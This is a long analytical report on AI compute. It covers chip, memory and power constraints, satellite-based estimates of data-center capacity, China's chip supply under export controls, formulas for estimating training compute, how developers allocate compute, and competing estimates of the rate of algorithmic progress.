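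A shortage of lithography machines could slow the growth of both wafer and memory production. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, and some customers already want to order for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue and processor makers for the rest, so faster memory expansion could leave fewer machines for TSMC. Estimating how many H100e the EUV machines could support requires assumptions about how many wafers each machine processes and how many EUV exposures each wafer needs, so the result is less certain than the ceilings for HBM or packaging.

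### Estimating a data center's power and opening date

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because they need so much cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds possible sites through news, permits and satellite images. It looks for rows of cooling units and backup generators, with an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution images are enough to date land clearing and roof construction, but counting the fans on cooling units requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better.

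Epoch then estimates power from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. For example, one building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to

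144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

because a standard cooling unit called a "tower ton" handles 3 gallons a minute and removes 4,396 watts of heat. By default, Epoch assumes that a site owned by Google or another hyperscaler draws up to 1.2 times its IT power in total. Cooling capacity should lie between the two, so the IT power is between 175 and 210.5 megawatts.

Converting IT power into a number of chips requires knowing the type of chip. When the type is unknown, Epoch infers it from the chips the owner was buying a quarter earlier.

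Epoch estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers. Epoch's model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method gives little detail on how to interpret satellite images.

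Permits show what a developer plans to build. Air-quality permits list the number and size of backup generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak power. Generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide for the largest sites, some of which have much less backup. Plans also change, so Epoch compares several sources where it can. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

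Epoch AI estimates a building's opening date from the latest images and the time that similar buildings took. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia where blurred fans and water vapor above the cooling towers helped show which buildings were running. One building looked structurally complete by August 2026, and the local government announced an official completion filing in September. Epoch added three months for installing servers and estimated that the building would open in late December. For a building still under construction, it averaged the roughly two years that earlier buildings at the site took and the 550 days it estimates for a similar one elsewhere, which gave an opening date of February 2028.

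A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build on average, though GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for individual projects. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, enough to fill 15 sites the size of Colossus 2, which has about 1.5 million. At the average build time, construction of those sites would have had to start around 2024.

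### Is power the limit?

Epoch expects those 23 million H100e to consist of 5.9 million chips. If each chip draws as much power as a B300, about 1.4 kilowatts, and the other computing equipment raises the total by a factor of 1.74, they need

5.9 million × 1.4 kilowatts × 1.74 = 14.4 gigawatts

Cooling and other facility overheads raise the total to between 17 and 20 gigawatts. Rubin chips probably draw more power than the B300, which would raise it further. Public figures for newly connected power are too incomplete to give a reliable ceiling, so any argument about whether power is the limit has to rely on indirect evidence.

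AI policy expert Lennart Heim gives part of the case for a power shortage in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Demand for gas turbines had been flat for a decade, so manufacturers can't quickly multiply their output. Some developers also build their own power plants so their data centers can open sooner, which suggests that connecting to the grid would take longer than constructing the building. Electricity shortages have already delayed some projects.

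Even so, the largest sites are still getting more power. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI finds. These rates correspond to yearly growth of 2.3 times for power and 3.3 times for computing capacity, so each watt supports about 43% more computing power every year. If the same improvement applied across the industry, 2.5-fold growth in computing power would require new power supplies to grow by

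2.5 / 1.43 = 1.75 times a year

SK hynix's finance chief expects cloud companies' secured power capacity to more than double in 2027, while their capital spending grows by more than 60%. This suggests power supply can keep up with spending, but the secured capacity may not be connected in time. SK hynix also has an interest in predicting strong demand for data centers.

Memory is more likely than power to be the global limit in late 2026, though power can still delay individual sites. If power were the main problem, unused chips would accumulate and buyers would have less reason to compete for high-bandwidth memory. Heim also named memory as a current shortage and said memory makers lacked the clean-room space to expand.

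### Export controls and China

US export controls restrict which AI chips China can buy and keep its chipmakers from legally buying advanced foreign HBM. They also block sales of EUV machines to SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

Total world HBM output says little about how many chips Huawei can make, so Epoch AI adds up the chips that each of its sources of memory can support:

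| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

These chips amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output. About a third of them depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China supplied domestically, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then, Epoch expects weaker chip performance to have started replacing memory supply as Huawei's main constraint.

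The difference is also visible at individual sites. Huawei's Horinger data center had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, or 5% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch puts it at 7%, which matches its projection that Horinger will have 104,000 H100e in late December. The site needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, roughly twice as much as a B300 system.

Licensed imports could add far more to China's computing power than Huawei's production. In December 2025, President Trump said the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. Because a license doesn't guarantee a sale, an analyst should count only delivered chips, using customs records or Nvidia's reported revenue from China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports 3 million H200s in 2026. These would add the equivalent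 of 3 million H100s, 3.4 times Huawei's expected output. The Council estimates that China couldn't produce that much computing power itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

The Council also claims that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. This doesn't fit Epoch's estimates, which imply that a hundredfold increase would give Huawei 88 million H100e, nearly four times Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

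Exports to China also affect supply elsewhere when memory is scarce. Three million H200s contain 423 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 1.47 million B300s, or 3.7 million H100e. If Nvidia had to make the H200s from new memory, other customers would lose more computing power than China gained. If it sold them from existing stock, there would be no such loss.

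## Estimating the compute behind a training run

Analysts estimate training compute either by counting the arithmetic operations that training required or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Both methods are meant to measure the final training run, not the experiments before it. The result can have legal consequences because the EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks" (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

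### Counting the operations

The usual formula for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeated text each time. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations per weight.

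DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Only the 37 billion parameters that are active for a given token count toward N. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high. The formula also leaves out some of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. That compute grows with the length of the text, so the formula underestimates the total for training on very long documents.

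Epoch AI prefers this method when the developer has disclosed enough, because the alternative usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

### Counting the chips

The second formula is

C = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40%,

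C = 100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400) = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30% utilization the estimate is 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50% it is 3.8 × 10^26. This example uses the H100's peak 16-bit speed, which is half the 8-bit speed used to calculate H100-equivalents. Using the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run would double the estimate.

The same run takes 216 million chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $324 million to $648 million. Analysts can also work backward from cost to compute. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI inferred that the training took 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

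When both kinds of information exist, one method can check the other. Epoch estimates from parameter count and training data that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta used 16,000 H100s, which would need about 70 days to do that much computation at 40% utilization. If Meta had reported a two-week run, at least one of the inputs would have to be wrong.

### Where the estimates go wrong

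Reinforcement learning complicates both formulas. In this form of post-training, the model writes many answers, a program or another model grades them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on one takes six. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens and trains on half of them:

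2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^12 + 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (0.5 × 10^12) = 1.85 × 10^23 FLOP

Applying 6ND to only the half of the tokens used for training underestimates the compute by 40%, and applying it to all the tokens overestimates it by 20%.

Chips also run less efficiently when a model is generating text, as it does during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, although their appendix gives 1% to 10% for the latter. If the 100,000 H100s spent 30 of their 90 days on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, total compute would fall from 3.1 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

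When a developer uses a large model to write synthetic training data for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include some of the large model's training compute. Epoch's database includes the compute of a pretrained model that becomes part of a new one, but there is no agreed rule for synthetic data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ruled out the problem for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by saying that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model, but most developers give no such assurance.

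A cluster's size can also be a poor guide to the compute used in a training run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 but trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000, according to Epoch AI. An estimate based on the whole cluster would overstate that run's compute about threefold. Meta never released Behemoth. Other companies may never disclose the runs they discard, so a database of known models would leave out the chips and money those runs used.

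When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch infers training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method tends to overestimate compute for newer models because better algorithms raise their scores. Epoch does not use it for reasoning models, which also gain from extra compute when they answer. Using these estimates to study how compute affects capability would be circular, because they are derived from an assumed relationship between the two.

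### How well the evidence supports fivefold growth

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and the cost of training by a factor of 3.5. Epoch fits the compute trend to models that were among the five largest when they came out. It had earlier found that compute grew by a factor of about 4 a year from 2010 to 2022, and later recommended a figure of 4 to 5. Those analyses covered different groups of models, so the rise to 5 doesn't establish that growth has accelerated.

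The largest published estimate is still 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4 (July 2025). xAI's previous model, Grok-3 (February 2025), took 4.6 × 10^26, and GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2.1 × 10^25. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 estimates imply growth of 3.9 times a year, just below Epoch's 90% interval of 4 to 6, though two models are a weak basis for a trend.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a training compute estimate for any 2026 model. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) notes "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025". Epoch's *Our latest work* page lists ten publications from November 4 to December 3, 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions a new training compute estimate.

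Even the older data are weak for the leading closed developers. Epoch's list contains 33 models:

| Precision of estimate | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3 |
| Low | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Speculative | 10, of which 8 have no number | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has a high-precision estimate. The list gives GPT-4.5 as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but an estimate based on cost is about three times as high. In September 2025 Epoch put the model's pre-training cost at around $200 million. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, or $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP, and at that rate $200 million would have paid for 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

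If compute and cost had kept growing at Epoch's rates from Grok 4 onward, the largest run of November 2026 would have used about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP and cost $2.7 billion. A developer could afford that, since Anthropic spent $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter. Runs larger than Grok 4's were also technically possible. OpenAI could have repeated Grok 4's training in about 17 days with half of its capacity at the end of 2025, at 40% utilization, if it could have used all those chips together.

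The evidence that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year is therefore good up to early 2025. For 2026, the 5-times trend is an extrapolation supported by spending and chip capacity, and no published training run confirms it.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before it. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

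Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, so tripling post-training would have added $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pre-training. By Epoch's rough estimate, the new techniques matched GPT-4.5's performance with only $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

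OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time, training data and compute for the necessary experiments, which cost more on larger models. OpenAI was also under pressure to avoid delay because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, but Epoch is unsure how much this mattered.

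GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but its development as a whole probably took more compute. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The change made the trend of 5-times annual growth a poor guide to the compute behind the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its training compute, while growth of 5 times a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. The fitted trend could still continue because it follows the largest models, some of which, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

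Epoch expected the effect to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, and further increases would add substantially to total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but the prediction can't be checked without an estimate of its training compute.

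### How long a run should last

Developers have increased training compute partly by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI separated the growth since 2018 into three factors: the number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, the length of runs 1.53 times, and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. Because growth factors multiply, each one's contribution is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three. For run length, that is

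ln 1.53 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 33%

Epoch AI estimates from more recent data that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If compute grew fivefold a year, longer runs would account for only 21% of that growth.

Run length can't keep growing indefinitely, because a long run ties a developer to old chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A run of T years has to start T years earlier, using the chips and algorithms available then. If these improve together at a continuous rate of g a year, the effective compute of the finished model is proportional to

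T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Beyond that point, the developer would do better to wait and start a shorter run with better technology. Epoch assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3 times a year and hardware price-performance 1.35 times, so

T = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch's 90% interval for the best length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The best length is 12 months if algorithms improve by only a factor of 2 a year, but less than 6 months if they improve by a factor of 6. Using Epoch's newer figure of 1.49 for hardware shortens the original estimate only slightly, to 8 months.

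The calculation assumes smooth progress and a developer that can't switch to better chips or algorithms partway through. An earlier version also considered growing budgets, which give developers another reason to wait. Epoch now gives budget growth less weight because it believes developers can add newly bought chips during a run.

On current trends, run length will reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If it then stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several sites. OpenAI has already done the latter. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any one cluster could provide, according to *GPT 4.5*.

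### Who uses the compute, and for what

Epoch's AI Chip Users data, published in September 2026, estimate how much computing capacity five leading developers had for all purposes:

| Developer | December 2024, H100e | December 2025, H100e | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
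| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, probably less than half of the world's working AI chips by computing power. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error.

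The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because their parent companies also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100e in operation. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's work and models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which gives about 1.6 million H100e. The 35% and 57% are largely guesswork. SpaceXAI's figure is much firmer because company statements describe most of its chips. Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher estimate for SpaceXAI of 635,000.

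The compute totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are measured slightly differently. Cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic's total includes that compute because Anthropic pays for it, while OpenAI's probably doesn't. Epoch thinks including or excluding it could change either total by 10% to 25%.

The distribution of compute across AI companies shifted in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center (about 280,000 H100 equivalents, or H100e) and part of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million H100e available in mid-2026 because SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 quickly.

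Final training runs use only a small part of this capacity. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to R&D, including about $500 million for the final runs of the models it released. Final runs therefore took about 7% of the total, experiments and other research took about 66%, and serving users took most of the remaining 26%. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget that year on research and training, according to Epoch AI.

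Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public:

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that follows the leaders can copy methods that already work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without those models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes Hailuo experiments.

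These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments often leave chips idle between jobs. For example, if OpenAI's final runs achieved 40% utilization and its other R&D work 20%, the final runs' 9.6% of R&D spending would have produced about 18% of the operations.

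## Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress from released models

Algorithmic progress is the yearly growth of A, the efficiency term in effective compute. This is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Analysts usually calculate it as a residual, the part of the improvement in capability that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists estimate productivity the same way.

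For each model, an analyst needs the training compute, a capability score and the release date. Release dates are easy to find, but many compute figures are rough or missing, and most benchmarks are informative for only a few years.

The estimated rate also depends on which capability the analyst holds fixed. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, or fell by a factor of 2.9 per year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, or fell by a factor of about 250,000 per year.

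### A line through the cheapest models

The first method needs little mathematics:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 40 on an index.
2. List the models that reached it, in order of release.
3. Keep only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. If the line falls by s OOMs a year, the yearly factor is 10^s.

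With only two models, the yearly factor is

g = r^(12/m)

where r is the older model's compute divided by the newer model's, and m is the number of months between them.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better and used about a tenth of the training compute:

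g = 10^(12/7.5) = 40 times a year

The newer model reasons at length before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run. But the two models performed about equally before post-training, so reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain.

Scher then applied the method to models released from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Some of his results were:

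| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 |

Across all levels, the median slope was 1.21 OOMs a year, a factor of 16. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, with weights he set by judgment, of 1.76 OOMs a year, a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. Leaving out only the level of 45 would lower the weighted mean to 1.39 OOMs a year, a factor of 25.

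The method breaks down when two models come out close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The formula gives

g = 5^(12/1) = 244 million times a year

OpenAI was probably already more efficient than xAI, and the formula treats that difference between companies as if the whole industry had become five times more efficient in a month. If the two releases had been a year apart, the same difference would have given a yearly factor of 5. A single model can also change the estimate greatly. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 became the first to score 50, and the yearly factor at that level, which had been 2.1, became 2.7 × 10^16. His weighted mean ignores levels of 50 and above.

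Errors in the compute data tend to make progress look faster. The method keeps the models that used the least compute, so a model whose compute Epoch has underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year because of a few wrong entries. Gaps in the data have a similar effect. GPT-4 was the first model in the dataset to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, although smaller models had almost certainly passed the lowest of these before it. The lines for those levels therefore start too high.

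To test for outliers, Scher removed one model at a time and refitted the lines. The slope ranged from 0.89 to 1.52 OOMs a year at a score of 20, and from 0.06 to 7 at a score of 10. Removing both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which a critic had blamed for the high result, lowered the weighted mean from 57 to 44 times a year but left the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure to quote.

Scher's overall estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training on about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher used his estimate to predict that within a year, some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 12.7-fold reduction, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the likely outcome. Checking either forecast requires the 2025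 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes its benchmarks over time.

### A statistical model of compute and time

The second method fits one equation to all the models, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a capability level. Erdil and Besiroglu developed it for image recognition, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adapted it to text. They measured capability by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is

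L = L₀ + a × e^(−pt) / N^α + b × e^(−qt) / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the number of years since a reference date. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The fit determines the other constants. Without the two exponential terms, this is a standard scaling law, which describes how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The exponential terms allow a later model to have a lower loss than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

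At time t, a model with N parameters performs like one with N × e^((p/α)t) parameters in the reference year. Data become more effective in the same way, at a rate of q/β. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

ln 2 / (p/α + q/β) years

Suppose, for example, that better methods have the same effect as doubling the parameters every 24 months and the data every 12 months. Since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

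The researchers collected results for more than 400 language models tested on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They had all the data the equation needs for 231 of these models, released between 2012 and 2023. They used at most three models from any one paper, so that near-identical models would not make the result look more certain than it was. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version sets L₀ to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

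The compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper rounds this to 8 months, which gives

2^(12/8) = 2.8 times a year

The interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science, gives a similar range of 2 to 6, which it attributes to a 2024 study.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the possibility that the preferred equation is wrong. Combining the ten best versions of the equation gives halving times from 1.5 to 17.6 months, which correspond to yearly factors of 256 and 1.6. Epoch AI now lists a yearly factor of 1.5 to 64 for the study, based on updated data.

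Developers introduced better methods while also training larger models, so the two effects are hard to separate in the fit. The equation also assumes that new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds larger savings in larger runs.

### Later estimates

The researchers behind the Epoch Capabilities Index replaced loss with a capability score, which let them include more recent models. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper uses the equation

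capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share the same methods but differ in compute. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore

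e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9

The whole estimate depends on k, which comes from only 12 models. The original Llama family gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. A smaller k raises the estimate in two ways: it attributes more of the improvement to b and less to compute, and it makes each increase in b equivalent to more compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons. Their formula is

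growth of efficiency = growth of time horizon / γ − growth of training compute

All three growth rates are continuous, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The paper estimates γ at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. It estimates the rate of algorithmic progress at 1.265 a year, which is a factor of 3.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 37).

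This estimate is sensitive to recent changes in the trend. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, it grows at a continuous rate of 1.19 a year. With compute growing fourfold,

1.19 / 0.454 − ln 4 = 1.23

which is a factor of 3.4, close to the published figure. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, as it may have since 2024, the same calculation gives a factor of 24.

The largest dataset is also the newest. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Their equation has separate terms for compute, release period and developer. The period term captures progress that developers shared. Over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods, this progress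 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5:

7.5^(1/1.6) = 3.5 times a year

On a mathematics benchmark, the reduction was 11-fold, or more than 4 times a year.

| Study | Method | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, compute and time | 2.8 | 1.8–6.3 originally, 1.5–64 with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index, main method | 6 | 1–50 across model families |
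| Same | Ordinary least-squares regression | 20 | 7–40 |
| Same | Cheapest models at each level | 10 | 2–400 across levels |
| Scher | Cheapest models, median | 16 | 2.1–30,000 across levels |
| Same | Cheapest models, weighted mean | 57 | Mostly 10–100 with other selections of data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5 | 1.9–37 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by developers | 3.5 | Not available |

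Epoch AI's summary of these studies rounds the time-horizon estimate to 3. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the figure was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He can see Anthropic's unpublished results, but he didn't explain how he got the number.

The disagreement matters for forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more hardware or human researchers. They did so in 49% of the simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress contributed more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

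### When developers are not equally efficient

The 2024 equation assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this assumption can seriously bias the result.

Suppose a developer with better methods can release a leading model without using much data, while its less efficient rivals need far more. The models with the most training data in the dataset then come from the least efficient developers, so extra data seem to help less than they do. The fitted β is therefore too low, and some of the benefit of larger datasets is counted as improvement over time. Dividing q by a β that is too low makes progress look too fast. The bias goes the other way if the most efficient developers also use the most data.

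Whitfill suspects that the first kind of bias is at work. In experiments that varied the amount of data but kept the methods fixed, other researchers found a β of about 0.37. The 2024 study found about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is q/β, it could be too high by a factor of

0.37 / 0.04 = 9

This correction applies to the continuous growth rate, so dividing the yearly factor of 2.8 by 9 would be a mistake. If the full correction applied to both parameters and data, the halving time would rise from 8 months to 72. The yearly factor would then be 2^(12/72) = 1.12, an improvement of 12% a year.

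Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass. The two values of β could differ for other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its dataset. He also ran simulations using the study's actual dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 93% when the correlation between a developer's efficiency and its use of data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

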